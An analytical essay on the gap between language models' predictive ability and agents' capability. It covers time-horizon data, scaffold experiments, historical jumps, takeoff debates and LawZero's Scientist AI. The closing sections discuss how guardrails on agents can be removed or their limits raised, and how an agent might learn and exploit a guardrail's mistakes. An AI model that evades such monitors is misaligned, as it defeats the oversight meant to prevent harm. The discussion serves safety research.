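A program could check the results of METR's original tasks, but it can't check the results of many jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

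These figures imply that agents at OpenAI succeed half the time on tasks that take a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of the working week reported for METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses similar data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do, and that the gap is growing. He finds that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

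METR's November results support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, according to an MIT Technology Review account summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The difference fits the way developers train agents. Reinforcement learning needs a quick signal of success, which is available in mathematics and programming but not in choosing a research direction. Where the signal is missing, poor results might mean that the model lacks judgement, or they might reflect an overhang, in which the model has judgement but nobody has found a way to train an agent to use it.

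### How much a scaffold adds to an unchanged model

The time-horizon series can't isolate the gain from planning, because the models changed along with the agents. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured that gain by changing only where the plan came from. They ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, a 30-billion-parameter coding model, inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub.

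| Source of the plan | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No separate plan | 42.8% |
| The same model | 48.2% |
| A larger open model, Qwen3-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% to 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gain to the quality of the plan. But the planner could spend up to 500 turns reading the code before the repair began, so some of the gain may come from extra exploration. The software and many of the fixes are also public, so a stronger model may remember some of them from training. Only the 5.4 points gained with the model's own plan clearly come from ability it already had, and much of the rest comes from a better model's help.

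The researchers then trained the small model on 576 successful runs by another model, GLM-4.7, each with a plan and its execution. Afterwards it solved 52.8% of the problems with no separate plan and 55.8% with its own. It also improved, by less, in scaffolds it had not trained in. With its own plan, it rose from 46.0% to 49.4% in OpenCode and from 35.4% to 42.4% in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of only about 100 lines that has no planning stage. The separate planning step still helped after training, adding 3.0 points in Claude Code (down from 5.4), 1.8 in OpenCode (up from 1.4) and 3.2 in mini-swe-agent (up from 1.8).

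The same experiments show that a poor match between model and scaffold can easily hide ability. Another model, Qwen3-32B, solved 29.0% of the problems in one scaffold and 8.0% in another, with no training in between. A version that other researchers had fine-tuned in the first scaffold solved 52.6% there but only 8.4% in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not read the format of the model's commands.

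Scaffolds can add much more when the task is regular enough to turn into code. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tests were questions about what people in a story know or believe, such as where someone will look for an object that has been moved. Each strong model saw the answers to 5% of the questions, wrote a scaffold and revised it a few times.

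GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% of the questions correctly without a scaffold. It averaged 76.3% across 57 scaffolds and scored 91.2% with the best one. The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so on this test a good scaffold raised the score more than a bigger model did. Even scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised its average to 68.1%.

The best builders achieved much of this gain by writing ordinary code for the unreliable steps, sending each kind of question to a procedure suited to it and forcing the answers into the right format, rather than by drawing out hidden reasoning. One of the four tests was so regular that rules could solve it completely. The tests also used single questions, so the study provides little evidence about long jobs.

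A stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash, gained 11 points from the same five builders, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 26. Gemini-3.5-flash started at 76.1%, so it had less room to improve, and both models closed roughly half the gap to a perfect score. On two of the four tests, where Gemini-3.5-flash already scored well, the scaffolds made it slightly worse.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness using features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long session.

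Better memory handling therefore added 37 points. Other models might gain less from a harness, since OpenAI could have trained Astra to work with those features. The standard harness would then put Astra at a disadvantage, as OpenCode did with the fine-tuned Qwen model. New models added more, though over a longer period. The best score was 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and it rose by about 62 points on the standard harness over the next six months.

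### The 2025 dispute over elicitation

AI safety researchers disagreed in 2025 about whether the elicitation overhang, the part of a model's ability that existing methods fail to bring out, had shrunk since GPT-4. Some thought it had shrunk or stayed level, because reinforcement learning had already brought out the abilities that were easy to reach. They noted that Claude Opus 4 solved 67% of SWE-bench problems with only a command line and 74% with a fuller scaffold. METR had worked hard on its own scaffolds and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for better-trained models. Spending far more computation on each task might show what models would do 6 to 12 months later, but at an impractical price.

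Their opponents thought that evaluators consistently underestimated the gap. Products such as Claude Code existed because scaffolds helped, and an hour spent learning to prompt well still improved results. Evaluators also couldn't test techniques that nobody had invented yet. The success of reasoning models had shown that earlier models had abilities most people had missed.

The two groups were partly answering different questions, since an overhang can shrink and still be larger than anyone has measured. They agreed more about messy jobs, such as running a small shop or using a web browser by looking at the screen. AI companies had spent much less effort on these jobs than on programming, and some researchers expected that more training and better scaffolds would remove many of the agents' mistakes.

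Later evidence favours the view that the gap had narrowed in programming, because the five-point gain from self-made plans is small compared with the gains from training. This may not hold in general, since the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a leading model released a year after the dispute depended heavily on its harness in an unfamiliar setting.

### Whether predictors are still ahead

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. These figures help distinguish a model's skill at predicting text from its skill as an agent. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5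 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91.

The figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the prediction stage and from the shift to reasoning models. METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which covers part of that period.

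If the figures are sound, this is the best evidence that a language-model overhang existed. Predictors about as good as GPT-4 could support agents with horizons of several hours, but developers took about two and a half years to build them. They had to discover that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, create training tasks and pay for the computation, and each advance reached users as another model release. That explains why the gap closed gradually, but it also means that a future gap need not. A developer with a strong predictor but no agents today would already know the method, and DeepSeek released its reasoning model less than a month after the base model it came from.

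The comparison may be misleading. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could distort the figures, and it admits that the test set is small. According to thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. GPT-5 could also read far longer inputs than the original GPT-4, which helps with long tasks but may barely affect a score for predicting code.

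Since early 2026, language models have improved at prediction much faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after a turning point in February 2026. Nine months of progress at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one. This is a jump by the definition used here, but in prediction rather than in agent capability.

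Agents' time horizons have kept doubling about every four months through this change, with no comparable acceleration so far. The gap between predictors and agents may therefore be opening again, or lower perplexity may not translate evenly into longer jobs for agents. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing important new mathematics once log-perplexity reached about 0.76. He presents this as a sudden transformation that could also happen in AI research. Thezvi doubts that the correlation proves lower perplexity was the cause, since other parts of the models were improving too. OpenAI cautions that written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026).

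Predictors don't appear to be years ahead of agents in programming and mathematics, where developers routinely train agents on each new model. They may be well ahead in work whose results are hard to check, but nobody has shown how much of agents' shortfall there is due to unused ability. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts that agents' progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training computation, because developers will no longer be able to increase it so quickly. If that happens while prediction keeps improving at its 2026 pace, new models will arrive with more ability than their developers have the computation to draw out.

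## How often technologies have improved in sudden jumps

Over many releases, agents built on language models got about a year and a half ahead of their earlier trend. Some technologies have improved far more abruptly. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons were then about two thousand times as powerful for their weight as those explosives. The frequency of such jumps gives a base rate, which is an estimate of how likely a jump is before considering the details of planners and world models.

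### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The main attempt to count such jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which extended it substantially until 2020. The group looked for technologies that might have improved suddenly, chose ways to measure each one, and collected historical data. This produced 38 trends, including building height, bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

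They measured a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention that now raises it to 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. The researchers judged that in 12 trends, a jump of a century or more also clearly broke from a regular earlier pattern. Ten events caused all the jumps that met both conditions.

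AI Impacts acknowledges that these proportions are too high for technology in general, because its researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Discover reported that they offered people between $50 and $500 for suggesting a strong example. The group therefore treats its figures as a rough upper bound, though it may have missed some jumps in trends it followed only briefly.

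Famous inventions often did not cause sudden jumps. Penicillin did not put the fall in American syphilis deaths ten or more years ahead of its trend. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump that large. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 helped start the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in an image-labelling contest, though that trend covered only two years.

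### What caused the largest jumps

| Event | What improved | Years of progress | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable extended a working technology across the ocean |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 | Newly discovered physics |
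| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 | A new class of materials |

Only the transatlantic telegraph closely resembles a case where one last component was missing. Telegraphs already worked on land, and messages crossed the ocean quickly as soon as a cable did. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that operators of the second working cable, in 1866, were sending telegraphs within a day of the ship's arrival in port. But the cable was much harder to supply than a planning loop. It took five attempts over nine years, and the first working cable failed after about a month. The gain also depended on message length. The first cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

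After the first cable failed, messages went by ship again for eight years, mostly because the project's backers could not raise support. The second cable then produced another jump, of 1,335 years. A pause in building agents could also end in a jump. Ships improved little during those eight years, but predictors would probably keep improving during a pause, so the jump could be larger than the one the pause prevented.

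The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped when aircraft passed a threshold in range, rather than when someone supplied a missing part. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft got faster every year after that, but they couldn't shorten the crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone who followed speed and range separately could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same point about the first intercontinental missile, which in 1957 caused a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate.

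Nuclear weapons are the closest case to a late discovery that makes a large unused ability available. Grace notes that people seem to have realized such weapons were possible only when building them was already worth an enormous effort. Even so, the United States had to spend about $23 billion in 2018 prices to develop them, and the bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the comparison with AI in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), arguing that no threshold of AI capability has special significance.

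An accepted theory may have discouraged people from looking for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Physicists took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until two researchers tried ceramics instead of metal alloys in 1986. The record passed 90 kelvin the following year, then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before the jump. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. If a new planner caused a jump, faster progress might well follow.

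### One late insight or a slightly worse version first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI might skip the levels around human ability. In his scenario, programmers lack only "one key insight" and take a long time to find it, so their system stays below human level while its other parts improve. Once they find it, those parts all become useful at once, and the system may go straight to far above human level. The overhang claim is the case where the missing insight is a planner and the other parts are a world model.

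Steven Byrnes presents a version of Bostrom's argument in *Foom and doom 1* (2025) and expects a new kind of algorithm to supply what is missing. A commenter on the post suggests instead that language models are already giant predictive world models, and that general AI will probably be a language model with some extra parts.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects smaller steps. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of a system is easier to figure out than the system itself, so someone will build the worse version first, and that version would already transform the world. He therefore predicts that the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, will double within four years before it ever doubles within one. He still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff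 Speeds*.

AI Impacts makes a related argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Millions of people can install a new audio player on the day it comes out, but sound quality doesn't jump, because the players it replaces were nearly as good. Developers are also unlikely to leave a cheap, valuable improvement unused until the end of development.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that similar technologies need not produce similar results. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, he says that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, but a reactor in that state was of little use. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the final plane's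 speed. His AI example is AlphaGo, which added little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in Go.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a sudden jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are similar although only humans build nuclear reactors. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so that ability could change suddenly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he similarly attributes the fast progress in Go to how little anyone had invested in the game before.

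Christiano's argument is strongest when a partial version gives a partial result and many people are trying to improve that result. Bostrom's argument requires a part that does almost nothing until it is complete, or that hardly anyone is looking for. The other parts must also keep improving in the meantime, which is unlikely unless they are useful on their own, because few companies would spend billions of dollars on parts that did nothing until someone found the last one. Aircraft met this condition because they were useful before they could cross an ocean. World models meet it too, since people will pay for forecasts, generated video and answers to questions.

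### Many people are already looking for better planners

Researchers have known how to build planners for decades, and someone put a planning loop around GPT-4 within about two weeks of its release. Christiano expects few easy, surprising gains in a field like this. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he says that the more people have searched an area, the more new pieces it usually takes to do much better.

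A crude planner also gives some of the benefit of a good one, as the chess experiments showed, so a developer who had one would close part of the gap before anyone had a good planner.

Developers may know how to build a planner without knowing how to build a good one for a particular model. Many wanted language models to reason better, yet the large gain in mathematics from reinforcement learning on written reasoning came only in 2024 and 2025. Competition among developers did not prevent that gain, but because of it, several companies soon had the method.

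A ban on agents would remove much of this competition. The first attempt to build one after the ban might then draw on several years of unused progress. Some researchers would probably still study planners in simulation, so that attempt would be better informed and the jump possibly larger.

Secrecy would have a weaker effect. If a laboratory kept a better planner to itself, other developers could not use it to close the gap between their own models and agents. The public might see a jump on the day of release, even if the laboratory had made steady progress for two years. Rivals working on the same problem would shorten the delay between development and release.

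A threshold in model accuracy could cause a jump even if everyone were free to build planners. Small errors compound over long jobs, so a planner using a model just short of the necessary accuracy would look useless, and people might stop trying. If they kept testing the same planner on each new model, they would see single steps become more reliable before long jobs succeeded, just as observers could have tracked the range of aircraft before 1919.

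### How far the base rate carries over to AI

The base rate of sudden jumps in the AI Impacts data depends heavily on whether one counts years or data points. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance each year of a clear jump of a century's worth of progress, or about 1% over a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. If AI sets two new records a year on some measure, that rate implies about a 25% chance over a decade. AI Impacts chose the trends behind both figures because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and the data don't show which figure is the better guide to a field that moves as fast as AI.

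A larger problem is that the AI Impacts study measures jumps in years of progress and counts only those of at least ten years. The length of task that AI agents can finish has been doubling about every four months, so a ten-year jump would be a billionfold increase, and a century-long jump would take 300 doublings, which is impossible. A three-year jump would be nine doublings, enough to take an agent from 16-hour tasks to tasks that need about four years of a person's working time, but it would be far too small for the study to count. The rarity of century-long jumps in bridges and ships is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could make a three-year jump.

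The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. This was about 400 years of progress if ship sizes had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years if their growth had been accelerating towards a limit in the late 1860s, as the data for warships suggest. Forecasters also have to choose a curve for agents' time horizons, whose growth sped up around 2024.

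An early version of the AI Impacts argument against a jump in AI relied on an "extremely low base rate" and about five verified jumps of more than ten years' progress. After searching further, the group had found 63 events by 2020, but most broke with trends too irregular for the jump to be clear. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not very common. AI Impacts kept the same totals when it updated the study in March 2021.

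The kinds of measure that jumped are probably a better guide to AI agents than the overall rate of jumps. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, and all other measures averaged 0.7. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two jumps between them, each smaller than a century of progress at the previous rate. An agent's success at useful work is closer to this last group, while its score on one benchmark is closer to a feature. But six trends are too few to prove much, and Grace left open whether trends jump less when more people work directly on improving them. The expectation that competition will make planners improve gradually depends heavily on the answer.

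## Arguments over building non-agentic models first

Competition keeps the overhang small, because developers try to turn each new model into an agent soon after it appears. Some safety researchers want developers to build powerful predictors first, and capable agents only when people know how to control them. Critics reply that this would let a large overhang build up.

### Why waiting could enlarge the jump

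The forum post *The Agency Overhang* made this argument in the spring of 2023. It defines agency as the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company, and treats a system as more agentic when it can manage plans with more steps. GPT-4 was already better than people at many quick tasks but could hardly carry out a long plan. The post warns that further training or a better scaffold might supply the missing ability within weeks or months, before people realised how dangerous the system could be.

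Programmers were already designing scaffolds to work with any model, so a scaffold that did little for one model could run on a much stronger successor the day that successor came out. A model good at coding might also improve its own scaffold, which takes far less computing power than training a new model. People had tried this with AutoGPT, although the writer didn't expect it to achieve much with the models of the time.

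One reader who had looked at AutoGPT's code expected it to plan very well once GPT-4 could read a few times more text at once. A year later, GPT-4o could read sixteen times as much, but its time horizon was still only minutes.

The writer who coined "planning overhang" worried that strong predictors would come before agents. People once expected the first AI agents to be weak all round. An early agent with a harmful goal would have had about as much influence as an ordinary person with poor judgement, so others could have learned from its failures. If strong predictors already exist, even a crude agent can get forecasts and plans from them as soon as it has a goal.

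Safety research that makes predictive tools more reliable, without making future agents safer, might help those agents more than it helps people. Suppose it improves a language model's plans from slightly worse than a person's to slightly better. People gain little, since they could already plan about that well. An agent that relies on the model for all its planning gains the whole improvement.

### Stopping scaling or building agents sooner

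*The Agency Overhang* recommends that companies pause large training runs, because every stronger model widens the gap. Meanwhile, researchers would experiment with agents built on weak models such as GPT-3. They would keep the results private and move up to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only if they understood how the weaker agents form goals. The writer warns twice against rushing to build agents to close the gap.

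The "planning overhang" writer reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that it may be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on predictive tools. In the writer's view, researchers will build agents whatever anyone recommends, and the first influential agents would then arrive while the tools were still weak.

Both writers want a small gap between models and agents, but they disagree about which of the two people can control. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, while anyone with access to one can write a planning loop. That favours limiting the models, but rival companies and countries would have to agree to stop.

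In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano noted that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, a small extra investment in agents could bring large gains. He called neglected agents "dry tinder" because they would attract heavy investment as soon as the incentive grew.

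Making the easy improvements early leaves fewer for later. Christiano guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day now, they would give back about half a day later. Taken by itself, this trade is worthwhile if

g × v > 1

where g is the number of days regained later for each day lost now, and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now.

Christiano thought a day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful (v = 2), because researchers could then study systems like the ones they were worried about. He expected later days to be especially valuable for policy, since governments respond to what AI can already do. If each day lost now gained half a day later (g = 0.5), the trade would break even. He considered any g from 0 to 0.9 reasonable. For the trade to be worthwhile, a later day would have to be worth only slightly more than a day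 now if g were 0.9, but more than ten times as much if g were 0.1.

The value of g depends on how neglected agents are. As Christiano pointed out, g must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because bringing everything forward by a day brings powerful AI forward by a day. It should be above zero in neglected areas, which can easily expand later, and below zero where investment is already high. In 2026 the leading developers train agents on every new model, so speeding up agents would probably recover little time later. A long ban on agents would make them neglected again, and the case for building some early would grow stronger each year the ban lasted.

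Christiano also thought that language-model agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Their scaffolds divide a job into steps that people can read, and a good scaffold lets a smaller model reach a given level of ability. Smaller models are less likely to hide their own aims. Even so, he was ambivalent about the overall effect of better agents. He strongly discouraged people from speeding up agent development as a way to improve safety, partly because other researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

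If GPT-4 could already transform the world with the right scaffold, his advice would instead be to prioritize noticing the overhang, slowing down the training of stronger models and getting useful work out of existing ones. His advice on training would then be close to that of *The Agency Overhang*.

### Objections from Christiano's readers

One reader agreed with Christiano that researchers should share what they learn about AI capabilities, but doubted that progress on agents would make AI safer. The reader argued that dividing tasks into readable steps hardly helped the models of 2023, and that the fastest way to get capable agents was to reward models for succeeding in complicated environments. In the reader's view, this teaches models to plan internally, where people can't easily check the plan, so speeding up agents would speed up the kind that Christiano considered less safe.

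Christiano replied that models would benefit more and more from written reasoning and tools, and that training on final results would make at most a marginal difference. Both sides were partly right. DeepSeek's model became much better at mathematics when it was rewarded for correct answers, but it improved by writing out longer reasoning.

Another reader pointed out that people who work on agents now will know how to get more out of powerful models later. Early work might therefore shrink the gap and still lead to more capable agents. By the same reasoning, developers who had not built agents for years because of a ban would need time to learn how. Their first attempts might leave much of the gap open, though stronger models could help them learn faster.

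The effect of publishing anything about agents also depends on what people would have built without it. Carefully testing an agent that strangers are about to build anyway adds little danger, but building a better agent than anyone else would have tried may add a lot. It is hard to judge, even afterwards, what others would have built. *Managing risks of our own work* (2023) explains why the team that ran the pre-release tests of GPT-4 removed details from a later report. It reports that AutoGPT's author said a description of those tests inspired him, though the team thought that someone would probably have built something similar soon anyway.

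Some people believe that momentum makes early progress speed up later progress, which would make g negative. Christiano disagreed, citing the previous ten years of AI, but admitted that the question was not straightforward. The calculation also assumes that the next big improvement won't be catastrophic, and one commenter was not convinced of that. If it is catastrophic, the half-day regained later for each day lost now would come too late to help.

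### Two paths with invented numbers

A made-up example separates questions that people often conflate in these arguments. The model score is what the best attainable planner could achieve with the best existing model, and the agent score is what agents in use achieve. The overhang is the difference between the two scores. At the start, the model score is 100 and the agent score is 95.

If developers build models and agents together, both scores rise by 15 points a year. After three years, models score 145 and agents 140, so the overhang is still 5 points.

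If developers hold planners back, models rise by only 10 points a year, because developers lose the income and experience that agents bring. After three years, models have reached 130 and agents are still at 95, an overhang of 35. If someone then builds a planner that closes 40% of the overhang, agents gain 14 points at once but reach only 109. The same gain would take about 11 months on the other path.

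The table shows the immediate gain, with the agents' new score in brackets, for different delays and different shares of the gap that the first planner closes.

| Years without planners | Overhang | Planner closes 20% | Planner closes 40% | Planner closes 80% | Agents if built together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 (98) | 6 (101) | 12 (107) | 110 |
| 3 | 35 | 7 (102) | 14 (109) | 28 (123) | 140 |
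| 5 | 55 | 11 (106) | 22 (117) | 44 (139) | 170 |

In this example, the jump is larger when planners are held back longer and when they are better. The largest gain in the table, 44 points, equals almost three years of progress on the other path. But every agent score after a delay is lower than the score without one.

The second result depends on restraint slowing the models. If models had still reached 145 after three years, the overhang would be 50, and a planner that closed more than 90% of it would take agents past 140. If restraint sent money and researchers into prediction, so that models reached 160, closing 70% would be enough. People who fear that a ban would eventually lead to stronger agents therefore need to argue that predictors would improve nearly as fast without agents, or faster, and that the first planners would be very good.

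Developers would probably build better planners after the first one. If models keep rising by 10 points a year and developers close 40% of the remaining gap every six months, agents would go from 109 to about 128 in the following year. Including the initial jump, they would gain 33 points in 12 months, more than two years' worth of progress on the other path.

Neither score measures how prepared people are. Without a ban, agents pass 109 after 11 months, and everyone has watched them improve. With the ban, agents reach 109 after three years, but they do so in a day, and nobody has dealt with anything stronger than 95. Governments and companies may handle this jump better than the steady rise if they use the extra two years or so to improve their defences, but worse if they conclude from three uneventful years that agents are harmless.

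Christiano also guessed that wider knowledge of what AI systems can do could cut the risk by tens of percent. During a ban on agents, that knowledge would have to come from controlled experiments, because there would be no agent products to learn from.

### What the Scientist AI guarantees cover

LawZero's Scientist AI is a detailed proposal for building non-agentic models first. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests three uses for it: helping scientists with research, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping people work out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. In the short term, the researchers plan to fine-tune an existing language model to check agents. Later they want to train a predictor from scratch, because a model that learned by imitating people may have picked up human goals.

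Bengio and colleagues describe how the later version would work. The training data would record most text as something a person claimed rather than as fact, and the predictor would learn to estimate what is true by explaining why people made those claims. No part of the training would reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. In their central result,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

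where:

- P(dangerous) is the probability that training produces a predictor that would cause a specified harm even when a guardrail checks its answers.
- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors with similar training scores, before training begins.
- C is the most that training could multiply that share.

R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, if a harmful plan needed ten safety checks to fail, and a random predictor failed each one independently 1% of the time, the chance of all ten failing would be one in 10²⁰. Even if training made that a million times more likely, the chance would still be only one in 10¹⁴.

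Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to favour dangerous predictors, because nothing in it rewards the effects of an answer. They treat this as an assumption, and it is the weak point in their argument. They also acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a training process meets their central requirement. The paper describes what the labelling of the data must achieve but doesn't give a finished method.

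Even if the proof is correct, someone could still exploit the overhang by adding a planner that supplies a goal. The proof bounds only the chance that the predictor steers events by itself. The paper also does not cover deliberate misuse.

A successful Scientist AI could well make the overhang larger. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become more accurate with more computing power. To check whether an action is safe, it also has to predict what would happen if someone took that action. A planner needs the same kind of predictions, and models that learn passively from records often get them wrong.

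### A planned agent with a guardrail

LawZero intends to go beyond building a predictor. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that with an honest predictor "you can actually just produce a policy out of it". The scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal. Bengio said that this had been a recent focus of his work, and admitted that his earlier talks had put too much emphasis on the non-agentic part.

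In the pump example, the safety question can rule out the best plan, which was to drain the pump and then clear the filter, with a 70% chance of success. Suppose the predictor also estimates a 5% chance that draining the pump will flood the control panel, and the guardrail rejects any action with more than a 1% chance of serious damage. The loop can no longer drain the pump, and its best remaining plan is to restart the pump twice, with a 35% chance of success.

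The guarded agent reaches only half of the possible success rate, and anyone could recover the other half by deleting the check or raising the limit to 10%. A better guardrail would narrow this gap by rejecting fewer good plans, but some gap will remain as long as it rejects any.

In the design Bengio described, one network estimates both whether an action would achieve the goal and whether it would cause harm. Developers could train the two abilities together, so that the agent avoids actions whose harm the network can't estimate reliably. This should prevent the agent from searching for plans that fool the guardrail. But anyone who has a copy of the network can stop using it to check for harm. Bengio said in the interview that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, and that the world therefore also needs international agreements.

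If the developers kept the network on their own computers, outsiders could get only the answers that the guardrail allowed. That would make misuse much harder, though someone might still assemble a harmful plan from many questions that each looked harmless. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of hostile questions.

A planned, guarded agent would therefore mostly determine who uses the overhang first, which can still matter a great deal. In the two-path example, suppose a guarded agent raises everyone's score from 95 to 109 after three years. A criminal who steals the model and removes the guardrail might close 60% of the gap and reach 116. The criminal would then lead by 7 points, compared with 21 if no one else had capable agents.

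*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a similar reason for eventually building a safe superintelligent agent. Hostile people might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and humanity might need a powerful agent of its own to defend itself.

LawZero might not be the first to build an agent from its predictor. Bengio said that LawZero's agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which his organisation can't afford. It had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. He hopes that a small demonstration will persuade companies or governments to pay for the full version. But if they see that the predictor works and add their own planners, the first agents may not have LawZero's guardrail.

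### Guarding other people's agents and sharing the tools

A non-agentic predictor could also make other developers' agents safer, which Bengio sees as its main use in the near term. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that the action would break the safety rules under each of several plausible interpretations. If any of these chances is too high, the predictor acts as a guardrail and blocks the action, so ambiguous rules make it more cautious. The predictor can do this without planning, because it only needs to forecast harm.

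This reply applies more to careless developers than to hostile ones, who won't install the guardrail. The guardrail may also fail against a very capable agent. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a guardrail needs to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. In the interview, Bengio said that a separately trained agent might learn which mistakes the guardrail makes and exploit them. One of Christiano's commenters had raised the same problem with using one language model to score another's proposals. If the first planner built after a ban were much better than earlier ones, developers could not have tested the guardrail against agents of that strength.

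The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated that a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio broadly agreed, although he thought a guardrail that specialised in predicting harm would need less computing power. He expects such a guardrail to give researchers more time to work on safe agents.

Another reply is that predictive tools would strengthen everyone, so a new agent would have less of an advantage. Eric Drexler developed a version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as designing a chip or developing another service. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, although no single system would have broad goals of its own. A new agent would then face companies and governments that already had tools as good as its own.

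Drexler's argument conflicts with the "planning overhang" claim that better tools help agents more than people. Each is plausible for a different range of tool ability. Tools weaker than skilled people add little to what those people can do, but they may give an agent its only means of planning. Once tools are much stronger than any person, both people and agents gain, and a person with the tool may plan almost as well as the agent.

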